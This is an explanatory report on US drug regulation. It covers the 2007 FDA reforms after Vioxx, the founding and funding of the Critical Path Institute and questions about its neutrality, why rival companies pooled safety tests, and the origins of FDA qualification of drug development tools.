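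If the FDA had had these powers in 2000, it could have ordered a new label for Vioxx within months of VIGOR. It could also have required Merck to study heart risk, although the study might have taken years and would have needed a suitable comparison group. The scientific argument about naproxen would have continued, but doctors would have known about it sooner.

Congress dropped several of the Institute's proposals:

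- It did not give the commissioner a six-year term.
- It did not require a special symbol on the labels of new drugs, which the Institute had wanted for two years after approval, together with limits on advertising to consumers. Congress instead offered companies a voluntary FDA review of their television advertisements, for a fee. The agency could also require a company to submit some advertisements in advance.
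- It required the FDA to consult its safety office on risk plans but did not give that office joint authority.
- It did not create the partnership for confirmatory studies in the form that the Institute had proposed.

Congress also got much of the new safety money from industry. It raised base drug user fees from $259 million in 2007 to $393 million a year, and added $225 million for drug safety over five years. It also removed the three-year limit on using fees for safety work, which met one of the Institute's objections. But the FDA now depended on the companies' fees to monitor drugs as well as approve them.

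### Faster development and better protection

FDAAA's critical path provisions were meant to make testing cheaper and more predictable, while its safety provisions gave the FDA more ways to intervene after approval. The two can support each other. For example, a sensitive test for organ damage can also help doctors monitor patients on an approved drug, and a regulator that can watch a drug closely after approval may be willing to approve it on less evidence.

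Some critics worried about that last possibility. The FDA's 2004 report had praised surrogate markers because they could shorten trials, but a shorter trial leaves less time for other harms to emerge. Counting ulcers through an endoscope gave a quick indication of how Vioxx affected the stomach, but even a better stomach marker would not have revealed the risk to the heart. Gilmartin acknowledged that APPROVe would have missed that risk if Merck had ended the trial before 18 months.

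Kweder defended the faster reviews that user fees had paid for. She said the share of approved drugs later withdrawn had stayed at 2.7 percent for decades. This suggests faster reviews had not led to many more bad approvals, but the figure gives a drug with a few thousand users the same weight as one with 20 million. The Institute also considered withdrawals only one indicator of safety.

Others feared that the new safety powers would obstruct treatment. Edward Langston, chair of the American Medical Association's board, praised Senator Tom Coburn in American Medical News (2007) for insisting that doctors, rather than the FDA, should weigh risks and benefits with their patients. Restricting who may prescribe a drug can keep it from patients who would benefit, particularly where few doctors have the required training.

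### How far Vioxx caused the reforms

Congress would have passed an FDA law in 2007 even without Vioxx. The Congressional Research Service names the expiry of the user-fee programmes, which supplied 18 percent of the FDA's total budget, as the main impetus. They were due to lapse on 1 October, four days after Bush signed the Act. Congress had renewed the drug fees in 1997 and 2002, and had allowed some spending on safety each time. Any senator with a plan for the FDA therefore knew that a bill was coming that Congress could hardly reject.

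Some of the ideas were also older than the scandal. Graham recalled that a panel in the late 1970s had recommended a separate drug safety operation with its own regulatory powers. By November 2004 the FDA was completing three guidance documents on managing drug risks, which it had probably begun before the withdrawal. The partnership provisions grew out of the Critical Path Initiative, which the Vioxx scandal had, if anything, delayed.

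Vioxx had much more influence on the safety provisions. The FDA announced its plan to strengthen drug safety, including the request to the Institute of Medicine, five weeks after Merck withdrew the drug. It set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board the following year. Vioxx was not the only cause, since Grassley had accused the FDA earlier in 2004 of suppressing a scientist's work on antidepressants and suicide among young people. But Vioxx had far more users than most withdrawn drugs, and its history showed how little the agency could do quickly after approving a drug. Congress put the new safety powers in the bill that renewed user fees, and Vioxx probably accounts for their strength.

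## How the Critical Path Institute was founded, funded and kept neutral

When Congress authorised the FDA in 2007 to enter critical path partnerships, the Critical Path Institute had already worked with the agency for two years. Its founders had started planning before the FDA published *Innovation or Stagnation* and raised most of their first money in Arizona. They needed the FDA's cooperation, but also had to convince rival companies that neither a competitor nor the regulator would control the work.

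### The founding in Tucson

In late summer 2003, Raymond Woosley, then dean of the University of Arizona's medical college, met a few friends for dinner at Vivace, a Tucson restaurant, to discuss how to speed up drug development. Jeff Jacob, a bioscience executive, turned their notes into a business plan, according to Kirkpatrick's *Critical Path Institute*, an article for the organisation's twentieth anniversary. The group wanted to produce methods that every company could use and to make use of Arizona's scientific talent. The second aim probably helped when the founders asked the city and county for money.

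Woosley already knew the FDA well. He had pushed the agency to regulate ephedra, a herbal stimulant, and had been a candidate for FDA commissioner. According to the Flinn Foundation's *‘Cowboy spirit’ inspires C-Path director*, he took the Arizona job rather than wait out a confirmation process in which he would have faced formidable opponents. He came to see C-Path as a chance to change drug development from outside the government.

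The FDA's 2004 report gave the Tucson plan a national purpose. Janet Woodcock, the senior FDA official who led the writing of the report, also worked with Woosley to launch the institute, as he recalled in a tribute that C-Path published. Jacob became the first chief programme officer and spent days walking the halls of the FDA looking for project ideas. The agency's staff therefore influenced C-Path's agenda from the start.

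An early plan called C-Path the "Institute for Global Pharmaceutical Development". Pink Sheet's *FDA Planning “Institute For Global Pharmaceutical Development” Consortium* describes a research centre to be formed by the FDA, the University of Arizona and SRI International, a nonprofit that develops technology under contract. The planners modelled it on the Moffett Center, which works on food processing and packaging. C-Path grew out of an existing centre for research on medicines at the University of Arizona, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Partners on FDA's Critical Path*.

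The university incubated the new organisation. In Davis's *Critical Path Institute*, Woosley recalls that some people tried to take the programme to California. Others in Washington said it would never survive so far from the capital, and he feared they might be right. C-Path opened in Tucson in 2005 with six employees.

### A memorandum with almost no obligations

Woosley signed a memorandum of understanding with the FDA on 14 September 2005, and Woodcock signed for the agency on 17 October. In the text the FDA published, the two sides agreed to cooperate on training and on applied research into new tools, including biomarkers, medical imaging and clinical trial design. They described C-Path as a "neutral ground" where universities, industry and government could test ideas.

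The memorandum contained no budget, staff numbers or specific projects, and it did not create "binding, enforceable obligations against any Party". Any activities the parties later agreed on would depend on their having the staff and money, and each project would need its own formal agreement where the law required one.

Under the memorandum's remaining terms, each side would appoint representatives and pay for them to attend meetings, and the two would review the arrangement at least once a year. The memorandum would last five years, but either side could leave with 30 days' notice. Both could still make similar arrangements with others.

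The FDA had therefore risked very little. It could withdraw within a month if C-Path failed, and it had not promised to accept any test C-Path produced. The lack of a promise was also useful, because the FDA could hardly have judged the results fairly if it had committed itself in advance.

The signed memorandum gave C-Path evidence of the FDA's support that Woosley could show to a company's lawyers. This probably mattered more to him than an enforceable contract. He told Davis he had always believed that drug companies "would come together as long as the FDA was encouraging them".

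### How Woosley designed the institute to be neutral

C-Path sold no drugs and had no say in whether the FDA approved one, so it met both conditions for a neutral third party. But companies would be giving it information they had previously kept secret, and they still had to trust one another.

Woosley's first safeguard was a formal legal agreement among the members of each consortium. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, a slide presentation (Woosley, 2010), puts the agreement and a coordinating committee first, then a written scope of work, and only then the sharing of methods and results among members. Woosley told Kirkpatrick that the agreement was how C-Path overcame doubts about whether companies could legally share scientific data at all.

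C-Path also held data that members contributed. Kirkpatrick reports that it collects details of failed trials' design and participants and protects the sources. A company could therefore contribute the record of a failed trial without giving it directly to a competitor.

Regulators took part as advisers. The FDA was not a member of C-Path's first project, the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, according to the agency's announcement, published in Drug Discovery Online as *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). The companies would test one another's methods, C-Path would summarise the results, and the FDA would decide which methods were reliable.

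In Woosley's 2010 plan, the FDA and its European counterpart advised members as they planned and carried out the research, then reviewed the finished submission. This let the companies learn early what evidence the regulators wanted. Because the FDA stayed outside the membership, C-Path and the companies remained responsible for what they submitted.

The last safeguard was what Woosley called "neutral funding". Companies paid fees to the consortia only for research, while grants from the FDA, another federal health agency, foundations and private donors paid for the institute itself. So if a consortium found that a company's favourite test did not work, the company could not retaliate by cutting the salaries of the people who had reported it.

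By 2010 the consortia included 28 large drug companies, more than 600 scientists and six patient organisations. The fee rule gave C-Path's staff some protection, but a dissatisfied company could still leave a consortium and take its research money and future data with it. The rule also made the institute more dependent on public funders, including the FDA.

### The partnership clause of FDAAA

C-Path's supporters helped give such partnerships a basis in law. Gabrielle Giffords, an Arizona congresswoman, was the lead sponsor of the bill that did so, according to Kirkpatrick, and Woosley testified before Congress, according to a timeline in BizTucson. The provision is now section 360bbb-5 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships*.

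The section allows the FDA to make collaborative agreements for research, education and outreach under the Critical Path Initiative. The partner must be a university, a group of universities or a tax-exempt charitable organisation, so a drug company cannot qualify. It must employ people with clinical and technical expertise in the biomedical sciences. It must also satisfy the FDA that it can:

- develop and critically evaluate tools that make product development more efficient or identify benefits and risks more accurately;
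- form partnerships with manufacturers, insurers, doctors, patients, academic scientists and government agencies;
- raise money from government, foundations and private individuals.

C-Path fitted this description closely, which is unsurprising given who had promoted the bill. Drug companies are on the list of organisations that a partner must be able to work with, but not on the list of funding sources it must be able to draw on.

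A separate paragraph requires the partner to promise not to accept project funding from any organisation that makes or distributes FDA-regulated products, unless its agreement with the agency includes an assurance that no source of funding will influence the project's results. A partner can therefore take money from Pfizer or Merck for a partnership project if it gives the FDA this assurance in writing.

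The wording covers "any source of funding", so read literally it also rules out influence by the FDA when the agency pays. But the section includes no method for detecting influence, no limit on the companies' share of a budget, no requirement for independent review of the findings and no penalty. The FDA and its partners must report to two congressional committees each year on the partnerships' activities, which gives Congress a chance to ask questions.

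Congress authorised $5 million for the first year, 2008, and later $6 million a year. In December 2022 it tried to extend the $6 million through 2027, but the amendment was written to replace a figure that another law had changed two weeks earlier, so the extension could not take effect as written. The printed section still authorises $1,380,822 for twelve weeks in late 2022. The mistake has apparently made little practical difference, since the FDA had already been giving C-Path far more than $6 million a year. This included an $18.4 million award in fiscal year 2022, listed in NIH RePORTER, a federal database of research grants, as *Critical Path to Public Private Partnerships*.

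### From Arizona donors to company fees

Local supporters paid for most of the early work. Kirkpatrick reports that the city of Tucson, Pima County, a family foundation and several business people were among the donors who helped raise $5 million. The FDA announced that the total had passed $11 million by March 2006, and it also credited the state of Arizona and other local governments. The $5 million probably refers to the initial campaign.

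The FDA's own contributions began with $675,000 for the first year of a collaboration with C-Path, which the institute announced in September 2006. The agency followed with a five-year grant in 2009. A second five-year grant, awarded in 2014, provided $2.1 million for the first year and up to $10.5 million in total, according to AZBio's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Continues Funding Critical Path Institute*.

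C-Path changed its rules on company money between those two grants. Carolyn Compton succeeded Woosley in February 2012, when government funding was declining. Within six months she had allowed fees from large drug companies to cover the institute's overhead as well as research, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model*. This ended Woosley's separation between research money and running costs, and companies were now helping to pay for the institute that judged their tests. Some people inside C-Path had worried that company fees would create conflicts of interest.

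Tax filings in ProPublica's *Critical Path Institute* show how the budget changed but do not list company fees separately. These fees probably make up most of the "programme services" category.

| Year to June | Total revenue | Programme services | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $9.6 million | $1.7 million | 18% |
| 2013 | $8.9 million | $3.0 million | 33% |
| 2014 | $8.4 million | $3.0 million | 36% |
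| 2019 | $16.8 million | $5.9 million | 35% |
| 2022 | $31.2 million | $8.1 million | 26% |
| 2025 | $46.8 million | $12.3 million | 26% |

This income was already growing before Compton changed the rules, and it reached about a third of revenue soon afterwards. Even so, C-Path spent $453,000 more than it received in the year to June 2013, its only deficit in the fifteen years of filings. Over the following decade companies paid more, but their share of revenue fell because grants and donations grew faster.

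Much of that growth came from the FDA. The 2014 agreement was supposed to be worth at most $10.5 million over five years, but it ran for ten and reached $97.8 million, according to HigherGov's *U18FD005320*. HigherGov traces about $80 million of this to particular federal accounts. Three-quarters of that $80 million came from the FDA's ordinary budget for salaries and expenses. The rest came from the National Institutes of Health, a fund for medical innovation and a trust fund for research on patient outcomes, so the FDA was also passing on money from other parts of the health department.

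In 2024, the FDA renewed the agreement until August 2029. NIH RePORTER's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships* records a basic award of $2.1 million for that year, the same sum as a decade earlier. A separately listed supplement added $13.4 million. If this pattern continues, the FDA could cut most of its support by withholding supplements, without ending the agreement.

### The latest accounts and the FDA's share

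In the year to June 2025, C-Path took in $46.9 million and spent $40.2 million, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). The FDA provided $20.7 million. C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025), a notice based on the annual audit, puts this at 43 percent of its funding and attributes the other 57 percent, $27.3 million, to non-government sources. These two amounts total $48.0 million, slightly more than the revenue in the annual report. As a share of that revenue, the FDA's contribution is about 44 percent.

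For several years before that, the FDA had supplied more than half of C-Path's funding. An earlier notice, reproduced by the Arizona Technology Council, put the FDA's share at 55 percent, or $17.6 million. In October 2024 C-Path (2024) reported 54 percent, or $19.4 million, and the next figure was 56 percent, or $23.7 million. The fall to 43 percent therefore looks like a sharp break.

Most of the fall came from growth in other income. FDA funding dropped by about 13 percent from its peak, while other income rose by about 45 percent. If other income had stayed level, the FDA would still have provided about 52 percent. C-Path also spent less federal money, down from $22.6 million in the 2024 audit to $18.7 million in the 2025 audit, according to ProcurementExpress' *Critical Path Institute*.

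The share for 2026 is less certain. C-Path (2026) again put it at 56 percent, or $23.7 million, in a press release dated 15 July. But the $42.6 million total in that release matches C-Path's revenue for the year to June 2024. The institute probably reused an old statement, so the audited 43 percent is the better guide.

### Testing the claim of neutrality

The FDA has been closer to C-Path than outside advisers normally are. In its 2006 announcement, the agency named itself as one of the three founding partners, and C-Path still describes itself as an "independent, public-private partnership" with the FDA. The agency has supplied about half of C-Path's funding in recent years, and it also decides whether C-Path's tools are good enough to use.

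Under one contract, the FDA paid C-Path to continue working with another nonprofit to obtain regulatory acceptance of several kidney biomarkers, according to AZBio's *US Food and Drug Administration awards Critical Path Institute 3 grants*. The agency was thus funding an applicant whose submission its own reviewers would assess. This gave the agency a reason to want the project to succeed, though it does not mean the reviewers were lenient.

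Some people have also had roles at both organisations. The 2025 annual report lists Woodcock, who signed the memorandum for the FDA, and ShaAvhrée Buckman-Garner as FDA advisers to C-Path's board. The tax filings for 2021 and 2022 list Robert Califf, who has twice been FDA commissioner, as a board member. James Greenwood also sat on the board while he was head of the biotechnology industry's main trade association.

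Mahajan and Gupta questioned whether the FDA should form partnerships with particular drug companies and predicted accusations of bias. A nonprofit convener partly answers this objection, because the FDA deals with a group of rivals through C-Path instead of choosing one of them. Companies outside a consortium can also use the tools that the FDA accepts. But members help choose which tools to study, so a small company that cannot afford the fees or spare the staff has less influence over that choice.

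C-Path responds to such doubts in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, saying that it does not discuss any particular product under development, or the review of one, with companies or regulators. It offers tools, data and methods that anyone may use. Its funding notices state that its publications do not necessarily represent the FDA's views.

This is a good answer to a company that fears its competitors will gain an advantage, because C-Path gains nothing if one company's drug beats another's. It is less reassuring for patients, whose interests can differ from those the companies share. If C-Path persuaded the FDA to accept a test that missed some injuries, every company could benefit from the mistake, so competition among them would not correct it.

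The answer also leaves out C-Path's relationship with the FDA. The institute measures its success partly by how many tools regulators accept, and the FDA is both its largest single funder and the regulator it most often needs to persuade. C-Path would therefore have good reason to hesitate before publicly criticising the agency's scientific standards. Receiving money from both companies and the FDA makes it less dependent on each, but not fully independent of either.

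C-Path's newer Translational Therapeutics Accelerator makes the rule about individual products harder to maintain, because it gives grants and advice to academic scientists who are developing treatments. In 2025 it awarded about $2.5 million, including $1 million for a type 1 diabetes project. C-Path also runs a consortium that develops tools for type 1 diabetes trials, and its members might include companies with competing treatments. The institute does not sell the treatments it supports, and the grants are small compared with its budget. But it now helps some drug candidates and not others, which Woosley's original design avoided.

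C-Path still meets the narrow definition of a neutral third party, but its accounts and board make it hard to call it independent of the FDA. Companies may not mind, because they joined partly to learn what the FDA would accept, and an institute with no connection to the agency could not have told them.

### Size, programmes and governance

C-Path has grown from six employees in 2005 to more than 160 now. Its annual report lists 26 active consortia and programmes, covering diseases from Alzheimer's to tuberculosis, and more than 1,600 participating scientists, regulators, doctors and patient representatives. Regulators have formally endorsed 41 of its tools. Its databases hold over 700,000 standardised patient records, drawn from clinical trials, hospitals and disease registries. C-Path still has its headquarters in Tucson and has a European subsidiary in Amsterdam.

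A new programme usually begins when a regulator, company, patient group or health association asks C-Path for help with a problem. C-Path checks whether there is an unmet need before agreeing. An experienced scientist then leads the programme with a small core team, while members contribute data and expertise and pay part of the cost. According to Goldman and colleagues, each consortium's scientific agenda determines its budget.

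The annual report names 15 directors, who serve without pay according to the tax filings. They include Jacob; Shaun Kirkpatrick, another bioscience executive who was at the 2003 dinner; and Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief lawyer of the FDA. In July 2026 Karen Bernstein, co-founder of the trade publication BioCentury, became chair, and the board appointed two new members. One of them, Milad Alucozai, is a biotechnology investor and an external adviser to the drug company Amgen. C-Path presents its board's mix of industry leaders, patient advocates and former senior regulators as consistent with its role as a neutral third party.

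Klaus Romero, who joined C-Path in 2007, is its chief executive. Under him, the institute has begun work on treatments designed for individual patients. It has also begun working with developers of new laboratory methods on ways to reduce animal testing.

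## Why rival firms shared safety tests once the FDA took part

C-Path's first project, the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, required drug companies to share their privately developed safety tests with rivals. In March 2006, eight large companies agreed to do so. Failed drugs had been costing them a great deal for years, and the law already allowed joint research, so something else must have changed. The FDA's involvement is the most likely explanation, although some of the evidence supports a simpler one, that no company could afford to do the work alone.

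### What the companies agreed to do

The FDA announced the consortium at the press conference where it released the Critical Path Opportunities List. The text in Drug Discovery Online refers to five companies but lists eight: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. SRI International, the nonprofit that had helped found C-Path, also took part.

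Each company would disclose the methods it had developed for a particular kind of test. Another member would then use those methods in its own laboratory to see whether it could reproduce the results. For example, one company might have found a protein that appeared in rats' urine soon after a drug damaged their kidneys. A second company could give rats one of its own toxic compounds, measure the same protein, and check the readings against the kidney damage visible under a microscope.

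C-Path would collect and summarise the results, with help from outside experts, and submit them to the FDA. The agency was an adviser, not a member, and planned to issue guidelines recommending the tests it found reliable and reproducible. The members began with tests for damage to the kidneys, liver and muscles, and their first output was the seven kidney markers.

Pink Sheet's *Critical Collaborators* reports that nearly a dozen large companies had signed up within about three months, up from the first eight. Membership later grew to 16 and then 18.

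### Why a private test was worth little to the FDA

The FDA said in its announcement that companies' private tests were "of limited value to the FDA" because no independent party had validated them. A company could use such a test to choose between its own compounds but could not count on it to persuade an FDA reviewer. If the protein in the rats' urine did not rise, the reviewer could not tell whether the kidneys were healthy or the test had missed damage.

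The agency had applied similar reasoning to genetic tests a year earlier. The FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005) reserved the label "known valid biomarker" for measurements whose meaning scientists widely agreed on. A marker could be only "probable" because a single company had produced all the data or nobody had independently verified them. Even a company that did excellent work could therefore need other organisations to confirm it.

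Publishing the work was not enough either. Sauer, Walker and Porter, who all worked on the consortium at C-Path, wrote in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2015) that regulators required significantly stronger proof than scientific journals did before accepting a biomarker. They called the reward for meeting that standard "regulatory certainty", meaning a developer's assurance that regulators would accept the method.

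One of the consortium's working groups described how an accepted blood marker for early muscle damage could help a company test a drug in healthy volunteers after it had injured muscle in animals. The company could raise the dose step by step while the marker stayed level, and might go beyond the highest dose that had been harmless in animals. Without such a marker, the company might have to stop at a low dose or abandon a drug that was safe in people.

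The FDA could also work more closely with companies on a shared test than on a drug. Sauer and colleagues point out that when the agency approves a drug, the company stands to profit while the regulator takes on a risk to public health. When the agency accepts a good test, every developer, the regulator and patients all benefit. Reviewers still had to judge the evidence independently, but they could discuss study design in advance without favouring one company's product.

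Some companies in Europe did seek acceptance of biomarkers on their own. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 biomarker procedures at the European regulator between 2008 and 2020. Companies started 36 of them. Only nine of the 77 ended in a formal opinion accepting a biomarker. Bristol-Myers Squibb obtained three of those opinions, for markers that helped it choose patients for trials of one Alzheimer's drug.

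Companies tied 20 of their procedures to a particular drug programme, and these three opinions amount to 15 percent of those. The other 57 procedures produced six opinions, or about 11 percent. These are not true success rates, because the numbers are small and some applicants wanted only advice. But they don't suggest that a company fared worse alone when it wanted a marker for its own drug. A general safety test is harder for one company to establish alone, because the test has to work on rivals' compounds too.

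### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accepted kidney test would be worth 10 to each of eight companies, and that sharing methods and data would cost each of them 2. The companies have a 30 percent chance of getting the test accepted without the FDA's advice, because they may run the wrong studies, and a 70 percent chance with it.

Without the FDA's advice, a company that joins has a 30 percent chance of gaining 10, so its expected gain is 3 minus its cost of 2, or 1. With the advice, the chance rises to 70 percent and the expected gain to 5. The FDA has raised the expected gain fivefold without paying the companies or promising to accept their test. A company that did all the work alone would pay 16 for something worth 10, so it would lose money even if the FDA were certain to accept the test.

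The industry's own evidence suggests that advice helps. In *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (2015), Lavezzari and Womack, who worked for two drug industry associations, reported a survey of companies' views on getting biomarkers accepted. They found that few biomarkers had succeeded and that early agreement on the standard of evidence was a key factor in success.

But any developer may use an accepted test, including one that contributed nothing. If the other seven companies would do just as well without the eighth, the eighth can stay out, save the cost of 2 and still use the test. The expected gains for that company are then:

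| The eighth company's choice | Without FDA advice | With FDA advice |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | 5 |
| Stay out | 3 | 7 |

Staying out is better by 2 in both columns. The FDA's advice makes the project more valuable, but it does not by itself give a company a reason to join instead of waiting for the others to finish.

A company should join only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 20 percentage points, or if membership brings some private gain. The threshold is 20 points because 20 percent of 10 equals the cost of 2. With eight members, few companies are likely to reach it. If all eight contributed equally to the 70 percent chance, each would add just under 9 points, worth about 0.9, and would need a private gain of more than 1.1 to justify joining. A company could add more if it held the only compounds known to damage one part of the kidney, since the others might fail without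 its data.

### What members gained that outsiders did not

Members could learn about one another's methods before the FDA had decided anything. A company that found a better way to detect liver damage through the consortium could immediately screen its own compounds with it and drop the harmful ones sooner. Wechsler lists this early warning among the consortium's benefits.

Some of the work was useful even without the FDA's acceptance. One group studied NT-proANP, a protein that rises in rodents when a drug strains the heart in a way that can enlarge it. Measuring it could replace heart scans in early animal studies. Sauer and colleagues thought the protein might not be a candidate for formal acceptance, but they still expected the results to change how companies tested drugs.

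Members also benefited from the patent rules. Companies could patent testing methods they developed through the consortium but had to give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. Wechsler describes this as an opportunity to license the resulting technology, so access may not have been free.

The rule mattered because many companies already held intellectual property on safety biomarkers. An earlier article, also called *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, lists this and cost as the two obstacles a consortium could overcome. The FDA's acceptance of a test allowed any developer to rely on it, but patents still applied, so an outsider might have to negotiate for a licence that members had already secured. This made the results somewhat less open than "precompetitive" implies, but it also gave companies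 a reason to join.

Members could also influence which tests the FDA considered. Woosley described the aim as agreement on the methods between the companies that would use them and the agency that would accept them. A company that stayed out risked having to use a test that suited its rivals' drugs better than its own.

James Shannon, head of pharmaceutical development at Novartis, gave Wechsler the more public-spirited explanation that the participants believed better markers of safety and disease were in everyone's interest. But he also complained that regulation had held back the science, and compared the rules to a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit. A manager who thought this would naturally value a project that might change what the regulator accepted.

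Wechsler saw that these incentives might not be strong enough. She warned that such projects could collapse if some participants did not do their share of the work or if they fought over intellectual property. She also thought the Critical Path Initiative could lose momentum under FDA leaders who cared less about it.

### Protection from the regulator's own reaction

The invented example leaves out the risk that sharing a test could harm a company's other drugs. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the results raise doubts about a drug worth 20 to the company. The expected loss of 2 turns the gain of 1 without FDA advice into a loss of 1, but with advice the company still expects to gain 3. A company worried about this risk might welcome the FDA's advice but hesitate to show the agency its data.

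The FDA had already encountered this fear in pharmacogenomics, the use of genetic tests to predict how patients will respond to a drug. Companies worried that reviewers who saw early genetic findings would demand new studies or restrict a drug to patients with certain genes. Around 2000, most large companies regarded the field as a threat to their markets, according to Pink Sheet's *A Milestone Moment For Pharmacogenomics*.

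The FDA discussed the problem with industry groups at a workshop in 2002, published a draft policy in November 2003 and completed it in March 2005. Under the policy, a company had to submit genetic data with an application for a trial if any of these conditions applied:

- it had used the results to make decisions about a particular human trial or animal safety study, such as which dose to give;
- it was using the results to support a scientific argument about the drug;
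- the test was already a known valid biomarker.

A company could voluntarily submit other, more exploratory results, and the FDA promised not to use them in decisions on drug applications. A special group of reviewers from across the agency examined the voluntary data so that, according to the FDA (2005), the data would not compromise the review of required submissions.

In return for showing its data, a company could meet the FDA's experts informally and hear their assessment. It also had a chance to influence the agency's future standards, as the FDA pointed out on its website. The agency suggested that a company might also revive an abandoned drug after finding a genetic test to identify the patients it helped.

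This protection had limits. The special group could also advise the reviewers responsible for a drug, so the separation depended partly on its members keeping the two roles apart. If new information later made the data relevant to an application, the company had to submit them again in the ordinary way. The FDA made its promise in a guidance document, which by its own terms did not bind the agency or give anyone enforceable rights.

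The policy covered the consortium's work only loosely. The FDA wrote it for genetic data but allowed companies to submit data on proteins, such as those in the kidney tests, in the same way. The FDA also said in the policy that new genomic safety tests in animals would ordinarily come out of an international public process involving scientists and drug developers. This gave companies some reassurance that the FDA would not suddenly demand a new test because a rival had submitted promising results. But when the FDA announced the consortium, it did not extend its promise about voluntary genetic data to the toxicity data that members would pool.

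The voluntary route was never very popular with companies, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA had received just over 50 submissions in about two decades when it announced that it was considering closing the programme. It issued a new draft that left the programme out, but still lists the 2005 version as final. By 2014 companies had become much more willing to use genetic testing in drug development, and the programme may have helped to reassure them.

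The programme received only about 50 submissions from the whole industry, which suggests that protection alone was a weak reason to share. It offered companies informal feedback on their data, whereas the consortium could lead to a test that the FDA accepted. The consortium's 18 members look impressive beside that total, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the programme usually dealt with one company's data on its own drug.

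### Protection from antitrust law

Companies also needed assurance that they could lawfully meet. Wechsler reports that dozens of lawyers had to define what the members could do together without violating antitrust law. The FDA's encouragement gave the lawyers useful facts, but they still had to do this work.

The companies could show that the FDA had publicly asked for better safety tests, that a nonprofit with no drugs to sell ran the project, and that the FDA, rather than the companies, would decide which tests to recommend. These facts would help in court, because a venture with a documented public purpose is easier to defend than a private meeting of rivals with no recorded purpose.

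But officials who encourage companies to cooperate cannot exempt them from the law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940). In 1935 and 1936, major oil companies ran an organised programme to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners and keep it from pushing down prices in the Midwest. They argued that they had only removed a destructive form of competition and that the resulting prices were fair.

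The U.S. Supreme Court held that price-fixing was illegal whatever the companies' intentions and however reasonable the prices. It also dismissed federal officials' knowledge or acquiescence as irrelevant, writing that "little need be said" about it. Congress might have pursued the same goal by the same methods, but this did not entitle private companies to do so. Only Congress could make an exception for good intentions.

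The consortium compared kidney tests, which was very different from buying up gasoline as the oil companies had done. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the oil companies' case from earlier ones in which competitors had collected and circulated business information without agreeing on prices. It had found no violation in those earlier cases, which the consortium's work more closely resembled. Even so, an FDA adviser's presence would not have been a defense if the members had used their meetings to discuss what they would charge for a drug.

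### Cost sharing or the FDA

In *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science*, Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid (2010) give the FDA most of the credit. They write that computer-chip manufacturers and cable television companies had cooperated successfully on standards and applied science, but that drug companies showed no willingness to share data or knowledge until the FDA launched the Critical Path Initiative in 2004.

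Woosley founded C-Path, so he had an interest in this account. The claim is also too sweeping, because in 1999 a group of drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, to pay for a public map of human genetic variation. But those companies were buying data that none of them yet had. Opening their files on toxic compounds was a bigger step, and it came only after the FDA had called for better tests and endorsed C-Path as the place to develop them.

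C-Path gave the companies a neutral organiser and a legal agreement at almost the same time as the FDA offered its advice, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more. An unrelated event may also have encouraged more companies to join in spring 2006. That March, volunteers in a British trial of an experimental drug, TGN1412, suffered nearly fatal reactions. Pharmafile's *Companies share secrets to reduce unforeseen phase I problems* (2006) said this gave the consortium new meaning. Planning had begun long before the trial, so the trial cannot explain why the project began.

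There is also good evidence that firms shared tests to split the cost. The earlier article on the consortium says that accepting a safety biomarker requires data on many compounds, which a single company cannot easily pay for. Sauer and colleagues, writing from the institute Woosley founded, describe safety consortia as driven mainly by their industry members and "encouraged" by regulators. This is a more modest role for the FDA than the one Woosley described.

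Rival firms also cooperated in a European project, SAFE-T, that a regulator did not have to convene. It began in 2010 as part of a large research programme financed by the European Union and the drug industry. It brought together 25 members, including drug companies, universities and hospitals, to test markers of kidney, liver and blood-vessel damage in people. But the members also wanted regulators to accept these markers, and the project started two years after American and European regulators had accepted the first set from C-Path. SAFE-T therefore does not show that rivals would cooperate if no regulator could use the result.

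In the invented example, companies need to share the cost because one working alone would pay 16 for a benefit of 10. But even a shared project loses money if its chance of acceptance is below 20 percent. The FDA's advice therefore made the project worthwhile if companies in 2003 thought their chance was 10 percent, but only improved an already worthwhile project if they thought it was about 30 percent. Their managers' estimates are hard to know, but companies had done little to pool their toxicity data before the FDA became involved, which suggests they thought the odds were poor.

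Even with the FDA involved, companies did not share everything. In 2015, Sauer and colleagues named lack of access to data and changing standards of evidence as the two main reasons new safety markers were accepted so slowly. Companies that used the markers withheld results to protect their competitive advantage and because their lawyers were cautious about liability for unsafe drugs. C-Path was considering an experiment in which a neutral third party would hold the data on an agreed set of markers. Consortia were also reluctant to work with one another, partly because each wanted to be the first to succeed.

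## How the FDA came to qualify shared drug development tools

The companies that pooled their kidney tests in 2006 hoped that FDA reviewers would rely on the results. At the time, the agency had no regular procedure for accepting a test independently of a particular drug. It tried out such a procedure on the consortium's kidney markers and then made it a standing programme, which Congress wrote into law in 2016. Developers have since proposed many more tools than the FDA has qualified, and companies still usually get new tests accepted through their own drug applications.

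### From one drug's file to a general finding

Suppose the maker of the arthritis pill measures a protein in patients' urine to show that the pill does not harm their kidneys. As part of its review of the pill, an FDA division examines the evidence for the test and accepts it, but only for that pill. A rival can't read the file, so it doesn't know what persuaded the reviewers and may have to make the case again to a different division. The first company may also have to resubmit its evidence with its next drug, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*.

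When the FDA qualifies a drug development tool, it finds that the tool can be relied on for a stated purpose under stated conditions, which it calls the context of use. The finding is not tied to a particular drug, so any developer can then generally use the tool in that way without the agency reconsidering its suitability. The tool can be a biomarker, a clinical outcome assessment (a measure of how patients feel or function, often a questionnaire) or some other method.

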